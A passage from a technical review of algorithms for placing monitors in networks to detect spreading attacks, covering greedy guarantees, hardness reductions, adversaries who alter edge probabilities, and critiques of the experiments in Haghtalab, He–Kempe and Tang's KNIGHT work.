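Suppose that the seed comes from a known distribution, and let U(M) be the average of U(M, s) over the seeds. This average is submodular, and the proof looks at the order in which a cascade infects the nodes. Fix one order and give a set of monitors a score of 1 if any of them comes before t, and 0 otherwise. Then add the same monitor to a set A and to a larger set B that contains A:

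- If B already has a monitor ahead of t, the new one adds nothing to B, and it cannot lower A's score.
- If B has no monitor ahead of t, neither does A, so the new one adds the same amount to both.

U(M) is the average score over all possible orders, and averaging preserves submodularity. The result also follows from the penalty formula for random outbreaks, with a penalty that jumps from 0 to 1 when the cascade reaches the target.

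The greedy algorithm therefore guarantees 1 − 1/e of the best payoff, apart from sampling error. Computing the payoffs exactly is #P-hard, so the algorithm simulates cascades. To keep the total loss from sampling below ε with probability 1 − δ, it bases each estimate on

(8k²/ε²) · ln(2k|C|/δ)

simulated cascades. The factor k² appears because errors accumulate over k choices, so each estimate has to be accurate to within ε/(4k). With eight monitors, ten candidate sites, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula asks for about two million cascades per estimate. In their experiments, Haghtalab and colleagues used 10,000, enough to estimate one payoff to within about 1.6 percentage points with 99% confidence.

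In the repeated model, the simulation also needs a stopping time. It can stop after (n/ρ) · ln(4kn/ε) rounds, where n is the number of nodes and ρ is the smallest nonzero edge probability, because by then the cascade has almost certainly reached the target.

### Why 63% is the limit even with one seed

In the maximum-coverage problem, the aim is to choose k sets from a list so that together they contain as many elements as possible. Even when some k sets contain every element, finding k sets that contain more than 1 − 1/e of them is NP-hard. Haghtalab and colleagues build a network that turns this into a monitoring problem with a single possible seed s:

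- Each set becomes a candidate monitor site, and each of the m elements becomes a node. A link that never fails joins each set to its elements.
- The seed has a link to every element, with edge probability 1/m².
- A chain of three links that never fail leads from the seed to the target.

The cascade always reaches the target at step 3, so a monitor has to become infected by step 2. This happens only if, at step 1, the seed infects an element of that monitor's set. In the repeated model, later attempts do not help, because an element infected at step 2 passes the infection to a monitor at step 3, and the attacker wins the tie.

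If the chosen sets contain a fraction α of the elements, the payoff is 1 − (1 − 1/m²)^(αm), or about α/m when m is large. The payoff is nearly proportional to coverage because the edge probability is so small that two elements are rarely infected at once. With 100 elements, covering all of them gives a payoff of 0.995% and covering 63 gives 0.628%, which is 63% as much. An efficient algorithm that guaranteed more than 1 − 1/e of the best payoff would therefore solve the NP-hard coverage problem.

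Tang notes that Haghtalab and colleagues consider only fixed placements. Their construction also limits randomised placements, although they do not draw this consequence. When there is only one possible seed, the attacker has no choice to make. The payoff of a randomised placement is an average over the sets it might draw, so it cannot exceed the payoff of the best set. The best randomised value therefore equals the best fixed value.

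Suppose an efficient algorithm always found a randomised placement worth at least 64% of the best value. At least one set in its lottery would be worth that much. In the network above, a set's payoff depends only on how many elements it covers, so the defender could score every set in the lottery by counting and keep the best, which would solve the coverage problem. If the algorithm supplied random draws instead of a full list, repeated draws would find such a set with high probability. That would be an efficient randomised method for an NP-hard problem, which would be nearly as surprising as P = NP.

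Hiding the draw can greatly increase the value the defender can reach, but it cannot raise the fraction of that value that an efficient algorithm guarantees on every network.

### How timing hides a set-cover problem

Against an attacker who sees the monitors, the worst-case value of a fixed placement is

V(M) = min U(M, s) over all s in S.

The three-site network shows what the race to the target adds. Let every link carry the infection in both directions without fail. Then add a hub linked to the seeds a, b and c, and a target linked only to the hub:

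| Seed | Infected at step 1 | Infected at step 2 | Infected at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | x, z, hub | Target, b, c | y |
| b | x, y, hub | Target, a, c | z |
| c | y, z, hub | Target, a, b | x |

Every cascade now reaches every site, so one monitor anywhere detects every attack, but sometimes too late. For example, a cascade from a reaches y one step after it reaches the target. Each site still protects against the same two seeds, so if only x, y and z can hold monitors, one fixed monitor has value 0 and two have value 1.

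Haghtalab and colleagues use this layout for any set-cover instance, with a seed for each element and a site for each set. A monitor protects against a seed only if the monitor's set contains the seed's element, so V(M) is 1 if the chosen sets cover everything and 0 otherwise. Even when k sets are enough to cover everything, finding a cover of at most (1 − ε)·k·ln|S| sets is NP-hard for any fixed ε > 0. Finding a placement of that many monitors with a value above zero is therefore NP-hard too.

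Krause and colleagues had proved a similar limit on extra monitors for worst-case problems in general, but under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

If the seed in such a network is chosen uniformly at random, the payoff is the share of seeds covered. The 63% limit for random seeds therefore applies to networks where the best placement never fails, as well as to networks like the previous one, where even the best monitors fail 99% of the time.

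### How many monitors are enough

When every link transmits with certainty, k·ln|S| monitors match the best k, and this number is almost exactly the lower bound. A site m protects against a seed s if m is closer to s than the target is. The algorithm lists the seeds that each site protects against, then greedily finds a set cover. The k·ln|S| bound follows from the same counting argument as for the 3,424 water scenarios.

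With random transmission, a site may protect against a seed only 40% of the time, so seeds can't be sorted cleanly into covered and uncovered. The 2015 algorithm therefore handles each seed separately, greedily picking k·ln(1/ε) monitors, enough to bring the payoff against that seed within a fraction ε of the best. It then installs the monitors picked for all seeds. Adding monitors for other seeds cannot lower the payoff against a given seed, so the combined placement reaches 1 − ε of the best worst-case value, apart from sampling error. It may need up to |S|·k·ln(1/ε) monitors.

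This result is weak when there are many seeds. If the defender may monitor the seeds themselves, |S| monitors detect every attack at the start, and the bound improves on |S| only if k·ln(1/ε) is below 1.

After the 2015 paper appeared, Haghtalab and colleagues learned of SATURATE, an algorithm by Krause and colleagues that meets a common target in every scenario. SATURATE applies here because the payoff for each seed is submodular. With it, the number of extra monitors grows with ln|S| instead of |S|. Its guarantee requires whole-number payoffs, which the defender can get by simulating 10,000 cascades for each seed and counting those that her monitors detect in time.

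A defender who can hide her draw has another option, since the averaging method that Chen and colleagues analyse needs only a greedy reply to each distribution over seeds. The table compares the bounds for k = 20, 1,000 possible seeds and ε = 0.05:

| Method | Transmission | Monitors needed, at most | Guaranteed worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy set cover | Certain | 139 | That of the best 20 |
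| Each seed separately | Random | About 60,000 | 95% of the best 20, minus sampling error |
| SATURATE on simulated counts | Random | About 340 | That of the best 20, apart from sampling error |
| Averaged greedy replies, hidden draw | Random | 20 | 63% of the best randomised value, minus a small error |

The factor in the last row equals the limit shown by the single-seed construction. After about 1,400 rounds, the error in that row falls to 0.05, excluding sampling error.

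A defender who must use a fixed placement and stay within budget has guarantees if the seeds are few compared with the monitors, but these guarantees require very large budgets. Udwani's formula gives no guarantee for ten seeds until the budget passes about 62,500 monitors. *An Asymptotically Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Multiobjective Submodular Maximization at Scale* picks each monitor at random, with probabilities set by a small linear program so that the expected progress is large enough for every seed at once. For the final placement to be good for all the seeds together, no single monitor can contribute much of the value. With ten seeds and a loss of 0.1 from the 63% factor, the basic theorem requires the best value to be about 1,200 times the most that one monitor can contribute, which takes at least 1,200 monitors.

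### Monitors beside the target, and slow alarms

The hardness results depend on where monitors are allowed. In the hub network, one monitor at the hub would detect every cascade a step before it reached the target. More generally, a cascade must infect one of the target's neighbours before the target, so if the defender can monitor all of those neighbours and the alarms are immediate, no attack can succeed unnoticed. The two constructions rule this out by restricting monitors to other nodes. That restriction is realistic if the defender controls only part of the network, but a defender who controls the area around the target should check whether monitoring all the neighbours is possible before running any algorithm.

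Real alarms are often late, because an analyst may need days to recognise an infection. Haghtalab and colleagues model this by giving each node a probability distribution over the number of steps between infection and alarm. The proof of submodularity then ranks monitors by when they raise the alarm. A monitor infected two steps before the target that takes five steps to raise the alarm counts as coming three steps after the target. Nearly all their results still hold with these delays. The result for networks where transmission is certain also requires the delays to be fixed, so that each slow monitor can be replaced by a path leading to a monitor that raises the alarm immediately.

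The same proof covers two cases they do not discuss. If a monitor sometimes misses an infection altogether, its delay can be treated as infinite in those instances. If the defender needs three steps to shut the network down after an alarm, she can add three to every delay.

Delay matters most for monitors near the target. If transmission is certain, a monitor with delay d protects against a seed s only if the distance from s to the monitor, plus d, is less than the distance from s to the target. If the target is seven links from the seed and the monitor is three, the monitor can be up to three steps late. A monitor on the last node before the target fails if it is one step late.

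A one-step delay makes the problem hard even when the defender can monitor any node. This can be shown by replacing the hub with a separate path of three links from each seed to the target. A monitor at a site linked to the seed raises the alarm at step 2, before the attacker reaches the target at step 3. A monitor next to the target raises it at step 3, and the attacker wins the tie. A monitor on a seed, or on the next node along its path, also raises the alarm in time but protects against only that seed, so the defender still has to solve the set-cover problem.

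### Several seeds at once

If several seeds are chosen at random, the infection order describes a cascade that starts at all of them. The same proof applies and gives the defender the same guarantee.

When transmission is certain, an attacker gains nothing by picking several seeds instead of one. If a group of seeds can reach the target undetected, the seed closest to the target can do so alone, because the other seeds can only trigger the alarm earlier. The k·ln|S| guarantee therefore still holds.

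With random transmission, using more seeds can improve the attacker's chance of reaching the target undetected. Suppose each of three seeds independently has a 1/2 probability of infecting the target at step 1, its only chance to do so, and any of them is certain to infect a monitor at step 2. The defender wins half the time against one seed but only one time in eight against all three. The algorithm that handles each seed separately guarantees nothing against such a combination. Haghtalab and colleagues do not know whether an efficient algorithm can give a similar guarantee when the attacker may choose any number of seeds.

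For a small fixed b, they treat every group of up to b seeds as one new seed. This raises the bound to |S|^b·k·ln(1/ε) monitors. SATURATE needs far fewer because its bound depends on the logarithm of the number of groups. With 1,000 possible seeds and groups of up to three, there are about 167 million groups, and a budget of 20 monitors grows to about 580, compared with 340 for single seeds. Computation is the greater obstacle, since SATURATE has to estimate a payoff for every group.

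### The attacker's own choice

Haghtalab and colleagues give an example, with one monitor and certain transmission, in which an extra seed can help or hurt the attacker:

| Seeds | Step at which the target falls | Step at which the alarm sounds | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 6 | Wins |
| First and second | 4 | 3 | Loses |
| First and third | 1 | 2 | Wins |
| All three | 1 | 2 | Wins |

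Adding the second seed to the first turns a win into a loss, so more seeds can leave the attacker worse off, and his payoff is not monotone. It is not submodular either, because it does not always show diminishing returns. The third seed adds nothing to the first alone, since the attacker was already winning, but it turns a loss into a win when he has the first two.

Finding the best group of seeds is NP-hard, and so is finding one that guarantees more than 1 − 1/e of the best chance of success. The proof again uses maximum coverage. Each possible seed represents a set and infects all its elements at step 1. At step 2, every element always infects the monitor and has a tiny chance of infecting the target. Since ties go to the attacker, his chance of winning is nearly proportional to the number of elements he covers.

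Wilder's EQUATOR, an algorithm for the defender, avoids listing all the attacker's options, but it needs a routine that finds the attacker's best reply. The construction shows that finding this reply is NP-hard when the number of seeds can grow with the network, even with only one monitor in a known place.

The hardness of finding the best attack gives the defender little protection in practice. Haghtalab and colleagues tested a greedy attack that repeatedly adds the most helpful seed until no seed helps or the attacker's budget runs out. With up to five seeds against five randomly placed monitors, it found the best attack in most of the 100-node networks. Its average shortfall was below 0.3% on those networks and below 3.1% on a large map of the Internet.

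An attacker may also be able to change the network itself. *POTION* (Yu, Torres and colleagues, 2020) studies how to alter a graph's structure so that a spreading process hits a chosen part of it with little effect on the rest, which helps the attacker stay undetected.

### What the experiments measured

Haghtalab and colleagues tested their placement algorithms on three kinds of network. Two were random graphs with 100 nodes. In the Erdős–Rényi graphs, each pair of nodes was linked with probability 0.5. In the Barabási–Albert graphs, each new node was linked to three existing ones, which produces a few highly connected nodes. The third network was a map of the relationships between the Internet's autonomous systems (blocks of the network under one administrator), with 68,526 nodes and 177,000 links.

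Each trial used one target, ten possible seeds and ten candidate monitor sites, chosen at random without overlap. Every edge probability was 0.5, and the results for each setting are averages over 15 trials.

When the seed was random, the greedy algorithm came very close to the best placement, found by trying every combination. On the Internet map, monitors beyond the fourth added little.

Three methods were compared against an attacker who sees the monitors. The first was a variant of the algorithm that handles each seed separately, and the second was the plain greedy algorithm applied to the worst-case value. The third was a quicker heuristic that repeatedly finds the seed the current monitors protect against least well and adds the monitor that helps most against it. The plain greedy algorithm was nearly optimal on the 100-node graphs but was the slowest. The heuristic was the fastest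 and did reasonably well. The variant of the algorithm with a guarantee did worst.

But this variant no longer had the guarantee. To keep it within the budget, Haghtalab and colleagues had it add one monitor for each seed in turn and stop when it had k. With ten seeds and a budget below ten, it may stop before picking a monitor for every seed. Its poor results are therefore evidence against dividing a small budget among the seeds. They are weak evidence about the original algorithm, which may exceed the budget and could have monitored most of the ten available sites.

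The two better methods can fail badly in the worst case. The plain greedy algorithm can go wrong when no single monitor raises the minimum. The quick heuristic can miss a good shared site. If each of ten seeds has its own site that always stops it, and one shared site stops all ten 99% of the time, the heuristic with one monitor picks a seed's own site. This leaves the other nine seeds unopposed, although the shared site would give a worst-case payoff of 0.99. Neither problem seems to have been serious in these trials. Worst-case payoffs were well above zero even with small budgets, so the greedy algorithm could usually find a monitor that raised the minimum. A network where transmission is certain would test the greedy algorithm harder.

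With only ten candidate sites, the true optimum is easy to find. Exhaustive search could have covered the Internet map as well, although Haghtalab and colleagues considered it intractable there for the informed attacker. They simulated new cascades for every placement. If they had recorded which sites each cascade reached before the target, they could have scored all 1,024 subsets of the ten sites with 10,000 cascades per seed.

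With only ten candidate sites, an algorithm has little room to go wrong. There are at most 252 placements of a given size, and with eight monitors there are only 45, each of which omits just two sites. A good result here is therefore weak evidence about choosing 20 sites from thousands. The trials also cannot test the guarantees that use extra monitors, because k·ln|S| already exceeds the number of sites when k is 5. The Internet map shows that the simulations can run on a large network, but choosing sites is no harder there than on the small ones. The trials did not include SATURATE, which has the best guarantee for a fixed placement with random transmission.

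The scores on the Internet map may also overstate how well every method works. A cascade that starts at a node with only one link dies immediately half the time. If the experiments count such cascades as successes, as the algorithm's estimates do, part of each score does not depend on the monitors. A baseline with no monitors would measure that part.

The random choice of sites also matters. A node on the Internet map has just over five links on average, so a defender who could choose her own sites could often surround the target with a handful of monitors. If those monitors raised alarms immediately, they would detect every attack in time.

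## An adversary who also sets edge probabilities

The placement methods described so far take the edge probabilities as given. In practice, a defender has to estimate them from past cascades, and an attacker may be able to change some of them. Researchers first studied the estimation errors, in the marketing problem of choosing who gets free samples, and their model also describes deliberate changes.

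### When small errors in the edges matter

*Stability of Influence Maximization* (He and Kempe, 2015) gives each edge an interval of possible probabilities and lets an adversary pick the true value from it. Its main example has two separate groups of n people, where each person influences any other member of their group with an estimated probability of 1/n. Each person then influences about one other on average, which is the threshold between cascades that die out and cascades that spread through much of the group. A company with one free sample to give away cannot tell the groups apart. If the true probabilities are somewhat below 1/n in the group it picks and somewhat above 1/n in the other, its sample reaches on the order of log n people, whereas a sample in the other group would have reached a fixed share of the n people there.

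In a simulated group of 200, a cascade from one person reached 24 people on average when every probability was 20% above 1/200, and about four when every probability was 20% below it. With errors of 50%, the averages were 67 and two. He and Kempe also tested four artificial networks and two real ones (one of co-authors and one of retweets about the Haiti earthquake). Errors of 20% or more, which they consider common, could badly distort the choice of seeds. Errors of 10% seemed to do much less damage, but their search method can only underestimate the damage, so the low figures do not prove a network is safe.

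Independent random errors are harmless by comparison. If the error on each edge is independent and averages zero, drawing the error and then flipping a coin with the resulting probability is the same as flipping a coin with the estimated probability. Errors cause trouble when they are correlated across edges or when an adversary chooses them.

The 2015 paper corrects a 2014 conference paper, in which He and Kempe claimed that the gap between a seed set's largest and smallest expected cascade is submodular. Three other researchers sent them a counterexample. In a chain from u to v to x to y, the first edge can have any probability from 0 to 1, and the other two always transmit. With a seed at u, the gap is three nodes, and adding a seed at v removes it, a change of −3. With seeds at u and x, the gap is one node, and adding v changes it by −1. Submodularity (diminishing returns) requires the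 second change to be no greater than the first. He and Kempe then proved that no efficient algorithm can approximate the largest gap to within a factor of n^(1−ε), for any ε > 0, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm. A defender therefore has no reliable general test of whether her network is sensitive to errors in the edge probabilities. Tang cites the 2014 version for the interval model, which the mistake does not affect.

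### Only the ends of an interval matter

*Robust Influence Maximization* (He and Kempe, 2016) studies how to choose seeds whose expected spread is a high fraction of what the best seeds for the true probabilities would achieve, whatever those probabilities are. The adversary picks each edge's probability from an interval to make this fraction as low as possible, and needs to consider only the interval's two endpoints.

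When all edge probabilities but one are fixed, the expected cascade from a given seed set is linear in the remaining probability x. It equals (1 − x) times the expected size with that edge blocked plus x times the expected size with it live. The best achievable cascade is the maximum of these linear functions over all seed sets, so it is convex in x. A linear function divided by a convex one cannot dip in the middle of the interval, so the ratio of the given seed set's cascade to the best achievable one is lowest at an end. Repeating the argument for each edge shows that the ratio reaches its minimum with every probability at an end of its interval.

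For example, suppose a sample given to Ann reaches 1 + 2x people and a sample given to Bob always reaches 2. Choosing Ann is worst relative to choosing Bob at x = 0, where she reaches half as many people as he does. Choosing Bob is worst relative to choosing Ann at x = 1, where he reaches two-thirds as many as she does.

The adversary still has 2^|E| combinations of ends to choose from, where |E| is the number of edges. A proof by He and Kempe shows that no efficient algorithm can come within a factor of order n^(1−ε) of the best ratio unless P = NP, even if it may exceed the seed budget by a small multiple of log n. If the adversary chooses from a list of N settings, a version of SATURATE reaches 63% of the best ratio, minus a small error, with about 1 + ln N times the budget plus a term for precision. This is useful for a short list but not for intervals, where N is 2^|E|. With the 26,013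 edges in Tang's experiment below, ln N is about 18,000, which is more than the number of nodes.

Other researchers have tried to avoid the long list. A second paper titled *Robust Influence Maximization* (2016), by Wei Chen and others, runs the greedy algorithm twice, first with every edge probability at the lower end of its range and then with every one at the upper end, and keeps the seed set that does better at the lower ends. *Robust Influence Maximization for Hyperparametric Models* (2019) ties the edge probabilities to shared parameters, so it can efficiently replace the continuous problem with a discrete one and obtain an extra-budget guarantee. *Hyperparametric Robust and Dynamic Influence Maximization* (2024) seeks the same kind of guarantee for networks that change over time.

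In He and Kempe's experiments, planning for the worst case often made little difference. They built separate influence networks for five Twitter topics, including the Iranian election and US politics. Even simple heuristics, when allowed 50% more seeds than the budget, did as well as seeds chosen greedily for whichever topic was the true one. In the experiments where each probability could vary within an interval, the robust algorithm was clearly better only when the uncertainty was very large, with intervals from zero to twice the estimated probability.

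But the interval experiments scored each seed set against only 12 settings: ten with each edge at a randomly chosen end of its interval, one with every edge at its low end, and one with every edge at its high end. He and Kempe left open whether an efficient algorithm can find the worst setting for a given seed set. They suggested that, with such an algorithm, a planner could alternate between finding good seeds for the settings found so far and finding the worst setting for those seeds. Tang's algorithm for placing monitors alternates in the same way, and its second step presents the same difficulty.

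### The (α, β)-monitoring game

In Tang's game, an attack θ consists of up to c₁ seeds and new probabilities on up to c₂ edges, each within that edge's interval. The attack succeeds if the outbreak reaches α nodes and no monitor detects it before it reaches β nodes. The defender's payoff ρ_θ(M) is the probability that θ fails against monitors M. Her best randomised placement solves the same linear program as before, with attacks in place of scenarios.

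The gap between β and α represents the time she needs to react. If an outbreak does serious harm at 1,000 infections and she must detect it 800 infections earlier to contain it, then α is 1,000 and β is 200. The 2018 preprint is inconsistent about whether the outbreak reaches α nodes or infects more than α. The journal version, *Toward Robust Monitoring of Malicious Outbreaks* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), uses "at least α" and says that β should typically be no larger than α.

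Raising an edge probability can only enlarge the cascade in the marketing problem, but it can help either side in the monitoring game. The attacker wants high probabilities on edges to the unmonitored nodes he needs to infect and low probabilities on edges to monitors. If an edge leads to a hub with 50 unmonitored neighbours and one monitored neighbour, his best choice depends on how many infections he still needs and what else the cascade has reached by then.

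Altering edges gives the adversary some control over a cascade's route, though each step remains random. *Strategic Attack & Defense in Security Diffusion Games*, by Waniek, Michalak and Alshamsi, departs further from the usual model, in which an attack spreads purely by chance.

### What one altered edge costs the defender

The three-site network shows the effect of a single alteration. Its links normally never fail, but suppose the adversary can lower one of them to a probability of 0.5. He picks one seed, and an alarm at any time defeats him. The defender's best worst-case values are:

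| Monitors | Fixed, no alteration | Randomised, no alteration | Fixed, one alteration | Randomised, one alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With one monitor, the defender still places it at x, y or z with equal probability. If the adversary starts at a and weakens the link to x, a monitor at z detects the cascade with certainty, a monitor at x detects it half the time and a monitor at y never does, so her overall detection probability is 1/2. She cannot do better, because the adversary can pick one of the six links at random, start at its seed and weaken it. A monitor at any site then detects two of the six possible attacks with certainty, two half the time and the other two never, which again averages to 1/2.

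If the defender fixes two monitors, say at x and y, the adversary starts the outbreak at a, which only x covers, and weakens the link to x. If she instead draws one of the three pairs of sites at random, this attack can succeed only when she draws x and y, and then it succeeds half the time. The outbreak therefore escapes with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Under any distribution, some pair has probability at least 1/3 and he can target it, so the best detection probability she can guarantee is 5/6.

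Without alterations, a defender with two monitors has no reason to randomise, because a fixed pair detects every cascade. Once the adversary can weaken a link, randomising the pair raises the detection probability she can guarantee from 1/2 to 5/6. A third monitor restores certain detection, because every seed then has two monitored neighbours and he can weaken only one link. If he could weaken two, he would weaken both links from one seed, and three monitors would detect the cascade only with probability 3/4.

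### The defender's reply

Tang solves the game with a double-oracle algorithm called KNIGHT, which repeatedly adds each player's best reply to a small version of the game. The defender's best reply is easier to find than the adversary's.

Tang proves that finding the best k monitors is NP-hard by turning the marketing problem into a monitoring problem. In the reduction, the attacker picks one of the n nodes at random as his seed, and an alarm at any time defeats him. The monitors M detect a cascade from v exactly when a path of live edges leads from v to M. If we reverse every edge, the same path leads from M to v. The detection probability is therefore the expected size of a cascade started at M in the reversed network, divided by n. So the k best monitors are the k best people to give free samples to in the reversed network.

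In the three-node network from the first section, a monitor at t detects a cascade from t with certainty, one from s with probability 5/8 and one from u with probability 1/2. These add up to 2.125, the expected size of a cascade from t in the reversed network, and dividing by 3 gives a detection probability of 71%. Because of this reversal, He and Kempe's sensitivity results also apply to monitoring. In their group of 200 people, one monitor would detect a randomly placed outbreak about 12% of the time if every edge probability were 20% above 1/200, and about 2% if every one were 20% below.

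The defender's payoff is submodular against any fixed attack, by the same argument as in the race to a single target. The only new case is an outbreak that falls short of α, where every set of monitors scores 1 and an extra monitor adds nothing. The greedy algorithm therefore finds a set of monitors whose payoff is at least 63% of the best possible against that attack.

Computing ρ_θ(M) exactly is #P-hard. Tang intends any alarm to count, so the proof sets α to 1 and β to the number of nodes. Under a strict reading, however, an alarm from the last node infected comes too late, because the outbreak has already reached β. In the three-node network, this would reduce the detection probability for a seed at s and a monitor at t from 5/8 to 1/4. Adding an isolated node to the network, which raises β by one, repairs the proof.

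### The attacker's reply

The proof that the attacker needs only the ends of each interval is shorter here than in the marketing problem. Fix a seed set, a set of monitors and every edge except one, and let γ be that edge's probability. The defender's payoff is

(1 − γ) × (her payoff if the edge is blocked) + γ × (her payoff if it is live).

This is a straight line in γ. Her payoff from a randomised placement is an average of such lines, so it is also a straight line, and its lowest value on an interval is at an end. The attacker can therefore move the probabilities of his altered edges to the ends of their intervals, one at a time, without losing anything. This argument works only if each edge has its own interval. If he had a fixed total amount of change to divide among the edges, his best attack might leave some of them partway.

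There are now finitely many attacks, on the order of |V|^c₁ · (2|E|)^c₂, where |V| is the number of nodes. If c₁ and c₂ are small constants, a computer can try them all and find the exact best reply.

The adversary cannot in general choose his changes to the edge probabilities separately, because they interact. Suppose the only route to a large unmonitored group consists of two edges in a row, and he can raise the probability of each from 0 to 1. Raising only one gains him nothing, so a greedy search for the most useful edge would overlook both.

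Tang proves that the attacker's problem is NP-hard when the number of seeds may grow with the network. The proof turns a set-cover problem into a network with a node for every set and every element, and a link that never fails from each set to each of its elements. With β = 1, every alarm comes too late, so the attacker only has to reach α nodes. If α is the number of elements plus the number of seeds, he succeeds exactly when his seeds are sets that together cover all the elements.

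A small change to the construction shows that the problem is also NP-hard when the attacker has only one seed but can alter many edges. We add a node with a link to every set and let the attacker raise the probabilities of up to c₂ of these links from 0 to 1. If he seeds the new node, he infects the sets whose links he chose, so choosing links is the same as choosing sets.

In both constructions the adversary's chance of success is 1 if a cover exists and 0 otherwise, so even a rough estimate of the best attack's success would solve an NP-hard problem. A defender may therefore be unable to find out how well a plan withstands the best attack, even if the plan is excellent. The constructions don't show how hard it is to find good monitors, because with β = 1 all placements do equally badly.

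### When the 63% guarantee holds

Tang's main theorem is that the double-oracle method returns a randomised placement worth at least 1 − 1/e of the best. As in Tsai and colleagues' blocking game, this follows if the greedy algorithm computes the defender's replies and the attacker's replies are exact. Trying every attack makes the attacker's replies exact, so the theorem is correct for constant c₁ and c₂, apart from the error in estimating payoffs by simulation.

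The guarantee can be weaker than it sounds, because the payoff also counts attacks that would fall short of α without any monitors. Suppose the strongest attack has a 70% chance of falling short when there are no monitors, and the best randomised placement raises the defender's worst-case value to 90%. Then 63% of the best value is 57%, which is less than she gets with no monitors. The greedy argument gives a stronger guarantee, because it bounds how much of the possible improvement is lost. Her plan achieves at least 63% of the improvement from 70% to 90%, so its value is at least about 83%.

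The theorem also extends to an attacker's oracle that is slightly inaccurate. If the oracle always finds an attack whose success probability is within ε of the best, the defender's guarantee weakens by at most ε. But the set cover argument shows that, unless P = NP, no efficient oracle can achieve any ε below 1 when the number of seeds or altered edges is large.

Tang's experiment is far too large for enumeration. It allows 30 seeds and 50 altered edges on a network of 8,114 nodes and 26,013 edges, for which the formula above gives about 10^353 attacks. The formula counts the same seeds and edges in every order, but counting each combination once still leaves about 10^256. Enumeration on this network is realistic for one seed and one altered edge, which give about 422 million attacks. At 1,000 evaluations per second, checking them would take five days for each reply. A second altered edge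 would raise the number of attacks to about 11 trillion.

The preprint describes no other way to find the attacker's reply, so its theorem does not cover its experiment.

The journal version changes the model so that the attacker in the basic game chooses only seeds. The intervals return in an extension that Tang and colleagues call a noisy diffusion model, meant to represent uncertainty about the edges. Leaving out the intervals makes the basic game easier to analyse, but enumeration is still impractical for an attacker with many seeds, because there are about 10^85 ways to choose 30 seeds from 8,114 nodes. The journal abstract gives no approximation factor, only a claim that the approach gives robust solutions in practice. The reference list of *Toward Robust Monitoring of Malicious Outbreaks* still includes the 2003 paper by McMahan and Gordon on which Tang based the theorem, so the published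 version probably keeps some form of the theorem.

The problem becomes easy in one important case, when the attacker can vary all the edges at once and an alarm at any time defeats him. Raising an edge probability can only help the monitors, so his best choice is to set every edge to its lowest allowed probability, whatever the placement. Extra seeds can only make detection more likely, so he uses one. The defender therefore faces just one scenario for each node, or 8,114 in Tang's network, and RSense gives her 63% of the best value minus a small error. An attacker who may alter only 50 edges is weaker, but his best reply is harder to compute because he must choose which 50.

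### Why one seed is not always best

Tang remarks that if α = 1, the attacker will never use more than one seed, since more seeds can only make detection more likely. This is correct when an alarm at any time defeats the attacker, but not for smaller values of β.

Suppose β is 3 and every unmonitored node has one outgoing link, which never fails and leads to a monitor. A single seed infects a monitor at the next step, when only two nodes are infected, so the attack fails. With three unmonitored seeds, the outbreak reaches three nodes before any monitor can detect it, and the attacker wins immediately. In general, an attacker with α = 1 and at least β seeds wins immediately unless the defender leaves fewer than β nodes unmonitored.

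The related advice to lower edge probabilities when α = 1 fails for the same reason. Suppose a seed has two routes. One reaches a monitor in three steps, after two unmonitored nodes. The other consists of two unmonitored nodes, and the attacker can set the probability of its first link to 0 or 1. All other links never fail. If β is 5 and he sets the probability to 0, the monitor is the fourth node infected and he loses. If he sets it to 1, five nodes are infected by step 2 and he wins.

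Tang uses the remark to reduce the number of attacks to try when α = 1 from |V|^c₁ · (2|E|)^c₂ to |V| · |E|^c₂. This is safe only if β is so large that every alarm counts. Even with this reduction, about 10^225 attacks would remain with 50 altered edges.

### Repeated attempts break the endpoint rule

Tang also states, without proof, that all the results extend to the repeated model of Haghtalab and colleagues, in which infected nodes keep trying to infect their neighbors. The submodularity result extends because it depends only on the order of infections, but the rule about the ends of the intervals does not, since the payoff is no longer linear in the edge probability.

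Suppose a seed can reach two groups, each with ten unmonitored nodes and one monitor, and all the nodes in a group become infected at the same step. The first group is always infected at step 3. The second is infected one step after an adjustable link from the seed transmits. Both α and β are 20. If the groups are infected at different steps, a monitor detects the outbreak after at most 15 infections, counting the seed and the intermediate nodes, and the attacker loses. If they are infected at the same step, the outbreak jumps from four infections to 26, so no monitor detects it before it reaches 20, and the attacker wins.

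He therefore needs the link to transmit on exactly the second attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability γ, the chance of this is γ(1 − γ), which is 0 when γ is 0 or 1 and 1/4 when γ is 1/2. An algorithm that tried only the two endpoints would calculate that this attack has no chance of success. For the repeated model, the attacker's oracle would therefore have to search inside the intervals as well, and the proof that it can find an exact reply by enumeration no longer applies.

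### What the Gnutella experiment measured

Tang tested KNIGHT on a snapshot of Gnutella, a file-sharing network whose nodes are computers. Each edge got a random probability between 0 and 1 and an interval centred on that probability. The defender had between 60 and 100 monitors, and α ranged from 10% to 25% of the network, or about 811 to 2,029 nodes. Each result is an average over 1,000 simulated runs.

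The defender did better with a larger α, a larger β or more monitors. These results follow almost directly from the rules of the game. A higher α requires more of the attacker, a higher β gives the monitors more time, and an extra monitor cannot make the defender worse off. The results are a reasonable check that the program works but do not show that its placements are good. Tang reports no comparison with the greedy algorithm, a fixed placement or random placement.

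The reported worst-case scores may also be too high if the program used a quick search for the attacker's replies, because that search may have missed a better attack. The estimation method is uncertain too. To save time, Tang uses a sampling technique designed to estimate the average size of a cascade, but does not explain how it tracks the number of infections before the first alarm. Ordinary simulation can track this number, but more slowly.

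It is also unclear from the experiment how much the altered edges contributed. Fifty edges are only 0.2% of the total. A node in this network has 3.2 outgoing edges on average, each with an average probability of one half, so a newly infected node would infect about 1.6 others early in an outbreak. Thirty seeds would probably start a large outbreak even without altered edges. Running the same test with c₂ = 0 would have measured their effect.

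A smaller network would allow a proper test of the theorem. With 100 nodes and 300 edges, an attacker who picks two seeds and alters one edge has about three million options. That is few enough to enumerate, so the resulting placements could be evaluated against the true best attack.

### Sensors that take turns on connected devices

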